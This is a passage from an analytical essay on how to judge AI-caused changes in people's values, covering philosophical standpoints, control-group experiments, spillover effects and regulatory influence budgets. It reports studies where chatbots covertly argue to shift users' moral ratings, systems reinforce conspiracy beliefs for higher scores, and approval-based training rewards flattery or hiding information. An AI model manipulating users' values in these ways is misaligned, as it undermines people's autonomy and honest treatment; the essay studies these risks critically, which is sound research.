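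The example doesn't show that the country has gone wrong. Another country might come to accept women as judges in ten small steps, and its public at the start might have refused the end result just as firmly. People approve each step in both cases, so their approval can't be used to distinguish the two. If people had compared whole paths, as Robeyns's example suggests they should, the public of year zero would have seen the fall from 70 to 20 and refused it. But this makes the judgment of the year-zero public final, which needs a justification.

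### Judging by earlier values

Earlier values have two advantages. Officials can read them off an old survey, and carers that did not yet exist cannot have influenced them.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to explore the choice of standpoint. In the model, a person scores what an AI system does, and the system can change how they score. In one example, Bob would score being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but at +100 once he believes in them. A system that maximises his initial scores doesn't show him any, which seems right. But if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when he starts using the system, it does best by showing him more of them, and by persuading him again if he ever has doubts. The paper also describes a therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial preferences, which might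 encourage unhealthy habits of thought that he would later have questioned.

The choice of year is also somewhat arbitrary. Year zero matters in the invented country because the carers arrived then. Forty years earlier the score might have been 85, and a critic who thinks earlier values are more authentic would have no reason to choose 70 over 85.

Past values may still deserve some weight. Pettigrew (2018) defends this view in *Choosing for Changing Selves* against the philosopher Richard Brandt, who thought it strange to decide what to do now partly by what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew imagines Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician. She gave up time with friends to practise and to study, so that she could support herself with other work. She has now lost interest in music and wants to study physics, and her earlier studying won her a university place. Pettigrew thinks she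 may reasonably give her old ambition some weight, just as a granddaughter may consider the wishes of a grandmother who made sacrifices for her education.

Many old people in the invented country nursed their own parents and expected their children to do the same for them. That is a reason to give the values of year zero some weight in decisions about their care, but not to let those values decide everything, especially for people who were children at the time.

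### Judging by later values

People usually know more after a change than before it, so their later judgment is an attractive standard. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a test of this kind for *nudges*, which steer people by how a choice is presented without removing any option, such as by listing the healthy dishes first on a menu. Under their test, a nudge is legitimate if the people it steers would judge themselves better off afterwards, given all the evidence and the ability to think clearly about it.

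Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul later saw a problem with this test, and *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) tries to solve it. Suppose someone prefers not to have children, and the government nudges them into adopting a child. They come to love the child and are then glad of the nudge. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) describes a case in which the government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail, and the new parent remains glad even after learning this. The approval is sincere, but the nudge produced it, so it is poor evidence that the nudge was acceptable.

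AI systems can exploit this weakness without anyone intending it. If a system maximises the scores that Bob gives at the time, it loses 100 points the first time it shows him a conspiracy theory and gains 100 each time after that, so it comes out ahead from the third time on. Carroll and colleagues think that judging everything by a person's final values is worse, because the system then has no first loss to make up for. They compare this standard with the usual way of training language models on people's judgments of finished answers, which may teach a model to win approval by flattery or by hiding information.

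*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the more an AI system can change what people want, the less their use of it shows that it benefits them. This matters for companies that measure success by how much people use their products. The paper therefore recommends independent measures of well-being, and changes that people can contest, reverse and endorse on reflection.

### Requiring approval before and after

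One remedy is to accept only changes that people approve of both beforehand and afterwards. Under this rule, the invented country could have moved from 70 to 65 but no further while the public of year zero kept its veto. The country that came to accept women as judges would have got stuck too.

Carroll and colleagues propose a strict version of this rule for AI systems. A system may act only if, under every set of values the person could come to hold, they would rate the result at least as highly as the result of the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this condition. Carroll and colleagues compared eight standpoints, including initial, current and final values, and found that each either allowed influence people would not want or was too cautious to be much use.

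Requiring approval before and after a decision can also allow too much. Pettigrew imagines someone who rates life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If they adopt, they will come to rate parenthood at 12 and life without children at 8. They prefer parenthood both before and after adopting, so the rule allows it, even though they end up with a life they rate at 12 instead of one they would rate at 120. The rule doesn't account for this drop because it depends only on which option people prefer at each time.

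### Weighing earlier and later selves

Pettigrew's own solution is to treat a person as a group of *selves*, one for each period of life. The present self decides on behalf of the group by taking a weighted average of how the selves rate each outcome. He illustrates this with two cases about parenthood.

| Case | Self that rates | Parenthood | No children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent | Before the decision | 8 | 12 |
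| Happy parent | After adopting | 128 | 4 |
| Unhappy parent | Before the decision | 128 | 120 |
| Unhappy parent | After adopting | 12 | 8 |

Suppose the present self gives itself three quarters of the weight and its future self one quarter. For the happy parent, adopting is worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38. Life without children is worth 12, since their values would stay the same, so they should adopt. For the unhappy parent, adopting is worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 and life without children is worth 120, so they should not. The exact weights matter little. The happy parent should adopt unless the present self has more than about 97% of the weight, and the unhappy parent should not adopt unless the present self has more than about 93%.

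Pettigrew concludes that a nudge is legitimate if these weighted ratings favour it both before and after. The weights are partly up to the person. He thinks people owe some weight to each of their selves, except any whose values they find morally abhorrent, and owe more to a past self that made sacrifices for them. They may also give more weight to selves they feel close to. Many people have never considered such weights. He would allow nudging them only if they would have chosen weights that favour the nudge. This test again depends on a counterfactual, but officials can get evidence about it by asking similar people who have considered the weights.

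The method is clearer than a choice between earlier and later values, but it has a serious weakness when a company can shape the later self. Suppose lonely old people now rate a life with an AI carer and no visitors at 0, and a life with family visits at 12. If a carer could make them so attached to it that they came to rate the first life at 200, the same weights would give that life 50 points, against 12 for the life with visits. Pettigrew could not deny these later selves weight on the ground that their values are abhorrent, since it isn't wicked to be fond of a machine. He does object that letting governments, or others with great power over people's lives, shape what people want invites abuse. That objection seems sound, and it applies to a company whose carer is someone's only companion at night. But it is an objection to the company's power, which no choice of weights can express.

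The method is also harder to use for a whole country. A person who decides to adopt will live with the result. In the invented country, some of the people who judged in year zero have died by year ten, and some of the adults in year ten grew up with carers. Weighing their values means dividing power between generations, and whoever sets the weights does so from the standpoint of a particular year.

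### The best argument for the no-AI world

None of these standpoints separates the change AI caused from what would have happened anyway. Suppose that without AI the score would have fallen from 70 to 50 instead of 20, because of smaller families and longer working lives. Someone who judges by the values of year zero blames the carers for the whole 50-point fall, while someone who judges by those of year ten sees nothing to object to. Only a comparison with the no-AI world shows that AI is responsible for 30 points. If the public in that world also tolerated shifts of up to 5 points, it would reject both a score of 20 and a return to 70.

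One of the eight standpoints that Carroll and colleagues consider is to judge a system at each moment by the values the person would have held by then if the system had done nothing. They assume that these values are known, so their model shows how well the standpoint would work if nobody had to guess them.

They find two faults. The first is that the system gets no credit for helping people improve their values beyond what they would have reached alone, although some people use tutors and therapy chatbots because they want to change. They illustrate the second with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but left to himself he never gets round to it. A system that serves the values he would have without its influence encourages him to write. He becomes a poet and hates the life, but the system keeps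 encouraging him because his uninfluenced self would have wanted it to.

So even complete knowledge of the no-AI world would not make it a safe standpoint. That knowledge would let us answer the causal question correctly, which is a strong reason to want it, but in practice nobody knows the figure of 50.

### Judging how the change happened

We can ask how people came to hold their new values without knowing what the world would have been like without AI. Nora Ammann takes this approach in a series of essays on AI and value change. In *1. Premise one* (Ammann, 2023), she argues that human values are open to change. In her view, a change is illegitimate to the extent that people could not determine it themselves, or could not slow, stop or redirect it once it had begun.

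Ammann illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. One is bored by it at first but suspects he is missing something, and spends weeks listening until he hears what his friend hears. Another joins a cult that uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love jazz. The third never looks for jazz, but a recommendation system keeps playing videos about it. All three end up with the same love of jazz, so any objection must concern how they got there. Ammann finds the first case legitimate, the second illegitimate and the third somewhere in between.

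In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Ammann discusses recommendation systems. A company that predicts what people will watch can improve its predictions by learning more about their tastes or by steering those tastes towards what it has predicted. She argues that companies profit from predictable customers, so this steering tends to make people's tastes simpler and more alike. An assistant that has to guess what its user wants for dinner could, without anyone intending it, guess better by narrowing the user's tastes until the answer was always burger and fries.

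A researcher who commented on the essay disputes part of this. Most recommendation systems choose whatever is most likely to get the next click and don't plan further ahead. Clickbait may make people less predictable, and the growing sameness may be a side effect. The commenter worries more about systems trained to get good results over many interactions, because these can learn that changing the user improves those results. In the commenter's view, well-meaning companies have this problem too, since nobody can yet specify which changes are legitimate. Both accounts could be right about different systems, and the difference matters for anyone who wants to regulate them.

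Ammann also worries about AI that prevents legitimate change. She draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of *value collapse*, in which people replace a rich value with a simple measure, lose sight of what the measure leaves out, and so have trouble correcting it. School grades, for example, direct attention to what they record and away from curiosity. AI can make this worse by applying a measure more thoroughly than people would. Someone reading job applications may come across an unusual candidate and rethink what the firm needs, whereas a system that applies fixed criteria will reject the candidate. An AI carer that sent families a daily score for steps, pills and sleep could have the same effect if a good score meant that nobody thought to ask about loneliness.

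This approach helps with the ten-step example. Investigators can find out whether the makers told people about the total shift since year zero, and whether the public could still have refused. If the nursing homes had closed and families had moved away by year six, the public's approval of the seventh step would mean little, because refusing would have left old people with no care. To establish this, investigators need records of what happened in the actual country, but they don't need to estimate the no-AI score.

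However, the public of year ten may be able to go back but not want to. The power to change course protects people only while they want to use it, and a gradual change in values can remove that wish without removing the power. Ammann could reply that the wish must also have developed in a self-determined way. But nobody chooses all their values from scratch. As Pettigrew notes, most liberals have given up Kant's demand that people be the only authors of their ends, and ask only that people endorse, on reflection, their ends and how they came to have them. The parent whom the government tricked into adopting does endorse both, so this requirement again relies on later approval.

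The same difficulty affects applying the approach to actual conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, gives criteria for rating whether an AI has distorted a user's values. Raters don't count a change as distortion if the user thought about the AI's view, integrated it and feels that the new view is authentically their own. They also disregard regrets that stem from therapy, religion or other people. Raters can apply these sensible rules to a transcript, but a user whom the AI had won over completely might also feel that the new view was their own. The criteria are therefore better at finding influence that people regret than influence they have come to welcome.

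*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) puts more weight on how people reach their decisions when considering which of their changing moral preferences an AI should follow. It argues that developers should follow a change if the later decisions reflect well-formed preferences, but may ignore it if people have stopped considering all the information in front of them. This is easier to check than a feeling of authenticity because researchers can test what people paid attention to.

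### Adaptive preferences

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He calls this an *adaptive preference*, one that adjusts, without the person noticing, to what they can get. He distinguishes it from deliberate efforts to want less and from learning by experience.

Suppose an old man in the invented country says he doesn't mind that his son never visits. He may have found that he likes quiet evenings and talking with the carer, or he may have stopped wanting visits because there weren't any. He would give the same survey answer in both cases, but only in the second would it be a poor guide to what is good for him.

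Telling the cases apart requires a counterfactual, because an adaptive preference is one that a person holds *because* an option is missing. We need to know whether the man would want visits if his son offered them. This counterfactual is much smaller than the no-AI world, since it concerns one option for one living person, and the son can make the offer. A government could give some families paid leave and see whether old people who said they didn't care about visits start asking for them. If they do, their earlier indifference was probably adaptive. If they don't, it may still have been, since a person can get so used to a loss that the preference no longer changes back.

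Elster's test is also limited for judging AI because the fox gives up on something out of reach, whereas AI mostly brings new things within reach, such as conversation at three in the morning. The test can show that people have come to hope for less from their children, but it is much less useful for judging whether they should have acquired a taste for machines.

*In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), by the philosopher Donald Bruckner, argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, namely those the person endorses. This is plausible for someone who takes up painting after an injury ends a sporting career. The old man's case raises Pettigrew's question of when the person must endorse the preference. Ten years ago he might have rejected his present indifference, and he may accept it now because he has adapted.

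### Progress without a goal

The philosopher Philip Kitcher offers a way to judge change without any fixed standpoint. In *The Ethical Project* (2011) and *Moral Progress* (2021), he argues that people can make progress by solving problems they already have, not only by moving closer to a goal. Doctors, for example, can improve medicine by curing one disease after another without any idea of perfect health. In the invented country, old people who fell at night used to lie on the floor until morning. The carers now call for help, and people can call this progress without knowing anything about the no-AI world.

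What counts as a problem also changes. In year zero, people complained that children hardly ever visited their parents. By year ten few people complain, and the makers might list the problem as solved. Children might be visiting more often, or people might have stopped minding that they don't. Surveys can distinguish these if they record how often children visit as well as whether people are satisfied. If visits have fallen from once a week to once a month while complaints have halved, the carers have not solved the problem of year zero.

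The public of year ten could answer that rare visits were never a problem, and answers like this are sometimes justified. People once worried about women travelling alone, and most countries were right to drop the worry without solving anything. Kitcher therefore needs a way to tell which complaints are justified. He proposes asking what everyone affected would agree on if they talked it over with the best available information and took each other's needs seriously. This resembles Habermas's ideal speech situation and has some of the same difficulties. The participants would also bring the values of a particular year.

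Officials could compare policies only on problems that the publics of year zero and year ten both recognise. Both presumably agree that nobody should be left injured on the floor all night, and that a carer should not lie to the person it looks after. This comparison gives a partial ordering of the kind Sen described, which holds under either public's values. It would rule out the worst carers but would not settle whether children ought to visit more, because the two publics disagree about that.

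## What experiments with an AI-free group can and cannot show

Nobody can observe what the public of the invented country would value without AI, but researchers can run a small experiment as a substitute. They recruit people, randomly assign some to use an AI system and the rest to go without it (the *control group*), and compare the two groups' answers afterwards. The control group's answers show, on average, what the users would have thought without the system.

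### How a control group works

Suppose researchers in the invented country recruit 10,000 adults whose parents live alone, and will ask them a year later whether grown children should care for their parents in person. Each adult has an answer they would give if their parent had an AI carer for that year and an answer they would give if not, and the researchers can learn only one of them. They toss a coin for each family to decide whether the parent gets a carer, and about 5,000 do. This makes the two groups alike on average in income, faith, distance from their parents and everything else that came before the toss, including things nobody thought to measure. If 52% of the carer group and 55% of the control group then say yes, the carers lowered support by an estimated 3 points, give or take about 2 points from chance.

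Nobody knows what would have replaced AI in a world without it, but this method avoids that difficulty. The control families choose their own substitute for the AI carer, such as a nurse or more visits, and the researchers only have to record it.

Where many people already use AI, researchers can take it away instead. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for 40 dollars a week. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. Having the second group give up AI for a day, rather than not at all, made the two groups' experiences more alike, so participants were less likely to guess which answers the researchers hoped for. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

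The people who went without AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect that would move someone ranked 50th out of 100 for loneliness to about 46th. They also met more people in person, though their general mood did not measurably change. Some wrote that they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. The trial did not measure values, but people who ask their relatives for more help may come to think differently about what relatives owe each other.

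Even in a careful trial, some people who are asked to avoid AI will use it. Of the people in the 14-day group who finished, 81% stayed off AI completely. If a fifth of an AI-free group uses AI anyway, and AI's real effect is 5 points, the researchers will measure only 4. They can divide 4 by 0.8 to recover the 5, provided that being in the group changed people in no other way. People also drop out. In this trial, 86% of the 14-day group finished, but only 74% of the one-day group did. If the people who left the one-day group were its loneliest members, the trial understates how much going without AI helped. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for dropouts and got similar results.

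The activity given to an AI-free control group can also affect the comparison. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), the control group played word games every day while the others talked to a chatbot. Four weeks after the study ended, 40 of the 65 word-game players who replied said they had carried on playing, compared with 14 of the 65 chatbot users. The games had their own appeal, so the difference between the groups depends on the games as well as on the chatbot. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), an experiment on political attitudes, some people argued with a chatbot and others did a writing task without AI. The chatbot users rated their mental effort at 7.02 on a nine-point scale and the writers at 6.41, so effort might explain part of any difference between them.

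### A lasting shift and a passing one

Two experiments from 2026 come closer to values, and their results seem to conflict.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate eight events from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one event, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the events, the chatbot tried to change the rating without the participant's knowledge. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated the events again straight afterwards, and 47 did so once more about two weeks later.

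Only 26 participants had given ratings low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness. Their average ratings were as follows.

| Chatbot's task | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argue for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral chat | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The chatbot moved people in both directions, and the shifts were still there after two weeks. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over that time, but the small changes between the second and third ratings could be due to chance.

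A weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway, since someone who gives an event a 9 one day may well give it an 8 on another. The average for the neutral chats would not show this drift, because falls in high ratings and rises in low ones would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation.

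The experiment also had no AI-free group, since everyone talked with a chatbot after each first rating, either about the event or about a neutral subject. It therefore shows the effect of a chatbot's moral arguments compared with neutral conversation with a chatbot. Teng and colleagues suggest that AI persuasion may last longer than human influence, because an earlier study found that people conform to others' opinions for only about three days, but that study used a different task. To compare AI and human persuasion, researchers would need a group that spent the same five minutes arguing with a person.

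In the other experiment, the chatbot did not try to persuade anyone. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, gave 200 American adults a series of three real dilemmas that people had posted online. In one, someone must choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner is happy. Participants wrote advice on each dilemma and then rated how much they resembled people with various values, with each answer running from 1 to 6. The researchers grouped these values into a personal side, such as achievement and independence, and a social side, such as tradition and care for others. A participant's score is the average for the personal side minus the average for the social side.

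Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. For the second, 150 people talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any value. The other 50 read a fixed text, written by AI, that restated the considerations in the dilemma. Compared with these readers, the people who talked with a chatbot moved towards the personal side by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. After the third dilemma, the two groups differed by between −0.06 and 0.08 points, depending on the chatbot, which is indistinguishable from zero.

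Rahman and colleagues' control group read AI-written text, which they call "an AI condition without conversation". If reading that text also changes people's priorities, their comparison subtracts that change from the result. The readers' scores moved gradually towards the personal side throughout, perhaps because of the dilemmas, the repeated questions or the AI text. Only a group with no AI at all could separate these causes. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think may explain some of the shift in the conversation group.

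The most obvious explanation for the different results is that only one of the chatbots was meant to change people's minds. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise, without AI, designed to make people value helping others. Researchers could still detect its effects four weeks later, which suggests that deliberate attempts to change values can have lasting effects.

The two experiments also measured different things. Teng and colleagues asked about the same eight events each time, so participants may have remembered the argument about the manager or their own last answer. Rahman and colleagues asked about general priorities, with a new dilemma and new questions each time, so their effect could last only if it carried over to a new case. They propose that a conversation brings certain values to mind and that these fade as people turn to something else, while the deeper order of a person's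 values changes only over years. This fits the timing, but it doesn't explain why the shift in Hong Kong lasted, unless people hold on to a judgment about one event more easily than a general priority.

Researchers could test these explanations together by giving some people a persuasive chatbot, some a neutral one and some no AI, then asking each group about old and new cases two weeks later. Until someone does this, neither experiment establishes a value change in the full sense. People who now judge one manager less harshly may care about fairness as much as before, and a priority that disappears by the next task is not a lasting change.

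### Studies without an AI-free group

Some researchers look for chatbots' effects on values in records of people's conversations with them. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that these records reflect real use better than a laboratory does, but were not designed to show causes. They have no control group, so researchers need a substitute for one.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied a possible loop in which chatbots learn opinions from people and repeat them back, making people more certain of what they already think and narrowing the range of opinions. They used about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with OpenAI's models through another website over a year. From the users' messages they extracted over five million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts close together. Their measure of diversity is high when two concepts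 picked at random have little in common. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5, a cheaper model. Qiu and colleagues then looked at the three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. They reasoned that most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on the day of a switch probably comes from the switch. On their main measure, diversity turned downwards at all three. They also followed the heaviest users individually, with six variants of the analysis. Diversity fell after new versions in all six, but the fall was clear enough to make chance an unlikely explanation in only two.

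The study uses the trend before the switch in place of a control group. But people were already using a chatbot by then, so the study compares a newer version with an older one, not AI with no AI. A student who asks about euthanasia for an essay also adds to the diversity of concepts, even if their own views have not changed. Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as early and call for randomised trials.

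*Who's in Charge?* had no comparison group. It used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. One rating was for the *potential* to distort someone's value judgments, which counted as severe when a user systematically left moral judgment to the AI, for instance by saying they trusted only its ethical guidance. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand reached that level. The potential to distort beliefs, values or actions was at least moderate in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

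The researchers then looked for signs that the distortion had happened. In 0.018% of conversations, people had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude wrote and later saying it did not sound like them. The researchers found no distorted value judgments, but they warn that this proves little, because people may not notice such a distortion or may never return to the conversation to complain.

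This study compares users with their own values instead of with a control group. To judge whether Claude changed a woman's view of her brother by calling him selfish, for example, the researchers would have to know what she thought of him before and what she would have concluded without Claude. The transcripts seldom show either. The researchers' ratings therefore show where AI could have influenced people's values, but not how much it did.

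A third approach uses real data to estimate what would have happened without AI. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) estimates how often people would have said certain words if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. For each word that ChatGPT favours, the researchers found a mixture of other words whose combined use had followed the same trend before the release. They used the mixture's later trend to estimate how often people would have said the favoured word without ChatGPT. This works only if ChatGPT did not affect the use of the other words. The researchers consider this the assumption most likely to fail, because ChatGPT might change all language a little. They therefore excluded close synonyms and used only words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids.

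Someone could try the same with values, using a mixture of values that AI doesn't affect to predict how many people would have kept their sense of duty to parents without AI. But it is much harder to tell which values those are. If AI carers change how much time families have, they may also affect people's views on work, marriage and religion.

### Why individual effects do not add up to a society

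Even if carers lower support for the duty by 3 points among families that have them, giving one to every family might not lower it by 3 points in the whole country, because a family's views may also depend on other families' carers.

Suppose instead that the percentage of adults who accept the duty is

60 − 3*c* − 6*t* − 6*n*.

*c* is 1 for families with a carer and 0 for the rest, *t* is the share of families in their town that have one, and *n* is the share in the whole country. The *t* term represents the influence of neighbours, among whom rare visits come to seem normal. The *n* term represents changes in national institutions, such as nursing homes that close and employers who expect longer hours. The share of people who accept the duty is 60% if no family has a carer and 45% if every family has one, so the full effect is 15 points.

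Researchers who randomize by family will find a difference of 3 points, because both groups have the same neighbours and live in the same country. If they randomize by town, giving carers to every family in a town or to none, they will find 9 points. No experiment inside the country can measure the other 6, since *n* is the same for everyone there. With other numbers in the formula, the family-level experiment could also exaggerate the effect or get its direction wrong.

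Research on social media shows that giving up a technology alone can differ from giving it up together. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) reports a study led by Leonardo Bursztyn that asked US college students how much money they would want to give up an app for a month. On average they wanted 59 dollars for TikTok and 47 dollars for Instagram. When asked to assume that most other students on campus would give up the app too, they were on average willing to pay for that to happen. *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) notes that many people use social media because other people do. An experiment that takes TikTok away from one student therefore mainly shows the effect of being left out.

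The largest experiments of this kind, run before the 2020 US election, included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*). A randomly chosen 27% were offered $150 to leave their accounts for six weeks, and the rest were offered $25 to leave for one week. People who left for longer took less part in politics online. But leaving for longer had almost no effect on how much they disliked the other party, how far apart they stood on the issues or whether they thought the election was legitimate. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of these experiments, found that leaving Facebook improved people's mood by 0.060 standard deviations and leaving Instagram by 0.041.

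Facebook may have affected how divided Americans are in ways these experiments could not detect. The people who left for six weeks still had friends who used it, and they still read newspapers that competed with it for attention. Allcott and colleagues warn that removing the platform for everyone could change how people get information and what the media cover. Their volunteers were also unusual. Meta, which owns Facebook, invited 10.6 million users, and about 53,000, or one in 200, agreed to take part and to leave for the money on offer. The findings may not hold for people who could not imagine leaving, and those are perhaps the people Facebook influences most. The trial by Zhao and colleagues, which borrowed its design from these experiments, may have the same problem with its volunteers.

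In Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model of the loop, the number of users can also determine whether people arrive at the truth. People estimate a quantity from their own observations and an AI's answers, and the AI learns from all of their estimates. Each person treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinion, so they count that opinion twice. Let *a* be the weight the AI gives each person's estimate, *b* the weight each person gives the AI's answer, and *m* the number of people. If *m* × *a* × *b* is at most 1, everyone eventually arrives at the truth. If it is greater than 1, they become confident of something false.

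Suppose both weights are 0.05. With 100 people the product is 0.25, and a pilot study would find the AI harmless. With 1,000 people it is 2.5, and the same AI would lead the whole group astray. The model is about facts, not values, and Qiu and colleagues note that people may give less weight to an opinion pooled from a larger group, which would weaken the effect. But it shows how an experiment's finding can be correct for its participants without holding for the whole country. *Fixed-Population Causal Inference for Models of Equilibrium* (2025) makes a similar point about policy in general, that officials who expand a pilot have to anticipate the indirect effects of many people responding to one another.

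Short-term effects also do not predict long-term ones. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the gap between the groups in the number of people they met each day widened by 0.014 standard deviations a day. At that rate it would reach an impossible 51 standard deviations after ten years. The gap must eventually level off or reverse, and two weeks of data cannot show when. Loneliness also fell more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, which suggests that AI's effects depend on years of habit. Taking AI away from a long-time user for two weeks does not undo those years, and it adds the annoyance of having to do without it.

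Haidt and Rausch, who argue that social media has harmed a generation, accept that present-day experiments alone cannot settle what caused a trend that began more than ten years ago. They also use surveys, company documents and the timing of the trend in different countries. That is a reasonable way to build a case, but it doesn't estimate what the trend would have been without social media.

### Finding the errors

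The no-AI world is still useful for designing or reading an experiment, because every difference between it and the control group is a possible source of error. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several that are typical of AI. Members of the control group may use AI without permission, people may influence one another across groups, and developers may update a model halfway through, so that it is unclear which version had the effect. Researchers can monitor the control group, assign whole teams or classes instead of individuals, and use one model version throughout.

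In the invented country, the control families have no AI carer, but they still use chatbots and read AI-written summaries. The trial can therefore estimate the effect of carers in a country where other AI is widely used, which is what a government buying carers needs to know. A critic who wants to know what AI as a whole has done to family duty needs a different trial.

Researchers can measure the influence of neighbours if they design the experiment to do so. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) discusses the assumption that people affect others within their own cluster, such as a school or a town, but not outside it. Suppose a third of the country's families have carers, and researchers randomly assign towns to have carers in none, half or all of their families. By the formula, 58% of adults accept the duty in towns without carers. In towns where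 half the families have carers, 55% of adults in the other families accept it. Neither group had a carer, so the 3-point gap can only come from the influence of neighbours.

The maker of the carers could truthfully advertise the 3 points from the trial of single families, and a campaigner could truthfully quote the 9 points from the trial of whole towns. The figures differ because the control families in the first trial had neighbours with carers, while those in the second did not. But neither control group lived in a country without carers, and both lived in one where nursing homes were closing. To measure the effect of those closures, researchers would have to randomly assign whole countries to have carers or not, then wait until the children had grown up.

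## Reaching a verdict without knowing which no-AI world is the right one

No trial can show what a whole country's values would be without AI, but a regulator may still want to limit how far AI moves them. Any rule that does this needs a baseline, which someone has to choose without being able to check it. The regulator can write one baseline into the rule, or consider every plausible baseline and act only on conclusions that hold under all of them.

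### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran propose a rule with a single baseline, which they call *bounded influence*. They expect AI systems to change what people want whatever developers do, so they try to limit how far and how fast. They compare a system's *policy*, meaning its way of choosing what to do, with a baseline policy. If θ(*t*) stands for people's preferences at time *t*, the gap at that time is

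Δ(*t*) = *d*( E[θ(*t*)] under the AI policy, E[θ(*t*)] under the baseline policy ).

E is the expected value, the average over the ways things might turn out, and *d* is some measure of distance. The AI policy is acceptable only if

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every step.

*B* is a budget for the whole period, and δ is a cap on the gap at each step.

In the invented country, the share of adults who think children should care for their parents in person fell from 60% to 45% in ten years. Suppose it fell by 1.5 points every year, and the regulator sets a budget of 50. If the share would have stayed at 60% without AI, the yearly gaps are 1.5, 3, 4.5 and so on up to 15 points.

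| Baseline | Share in year ten without AI | AI's effect in year ten | Sum of the ten yearly gaps | Within the budget of 50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | 60% | −15 | 82.5 | No |
| Falls 1 point a year | 50% | −5 | 27.5 | Yes |
| Falls 2 points a year | 40% | +5 | 27.5 | Yes |

The two falling baselines give the same sum because the formula measures only distance, not whether AI sped up the decline or slowed it. The result also depends so much on the baseline that the maker of the carers could go from failing to passing without changing any code, by persuading the regulator that the duty was already losing a point a year.

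Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits the size of the gap. With a cap of 10 points, carers that opened a 9-point gap in their first year and held it there would stay within the cap, while carers that took ten years to open an 11-point gap would exceed it. A regulator who cares about speed should cap how much the gap grows each year.

The budget also depends on the period, because a lasting shift counts again every year. Against the baseline that falls 1 point a year, the carers still pass after ten years but fail in year fourteen. Because the formula compares averages, it would show no influence from carers that strengthened the duty in half the families and weakened it equally in the other half.

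### Doing nothing as the baseline

This proposal builds on the model by Carroll and colleagues, who argue that nobody can say an AI system influenced a person without answering "relative to what?" They compare the system with an *inaction policy*, under which it always does nothing. A system influences someone if it changes the probabilities of the courses the person's values might take. This definition compares whole distributions, so it would detect the influence of the carers that pull families in opposite directions.

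Carroll and colleagues study one objective that allows no influence in this sense, which amounts to a budget of zero. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy under that objective is to do nothing. Their demand for approval from every set of values a person could come to hold also favours inaction. Inaction always passes, and the more those values disagree, the fewer other policies pass. They suggest that where nothing else passes, developers might ask whether to build the system at all. Kanwal and Tran think a rule that would so often recommend inaction is of little use, and their budget permits some influence.

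It is also hard to say what doing nothing means for a whole country. A country where machine carers sit idle is different from one where nobody has ever built them, because relatives who trust the machines may still stay away. Carroll and colleagues admit that inaction is hard to define in practice, and advise more caution about influence where it is hardest to define.

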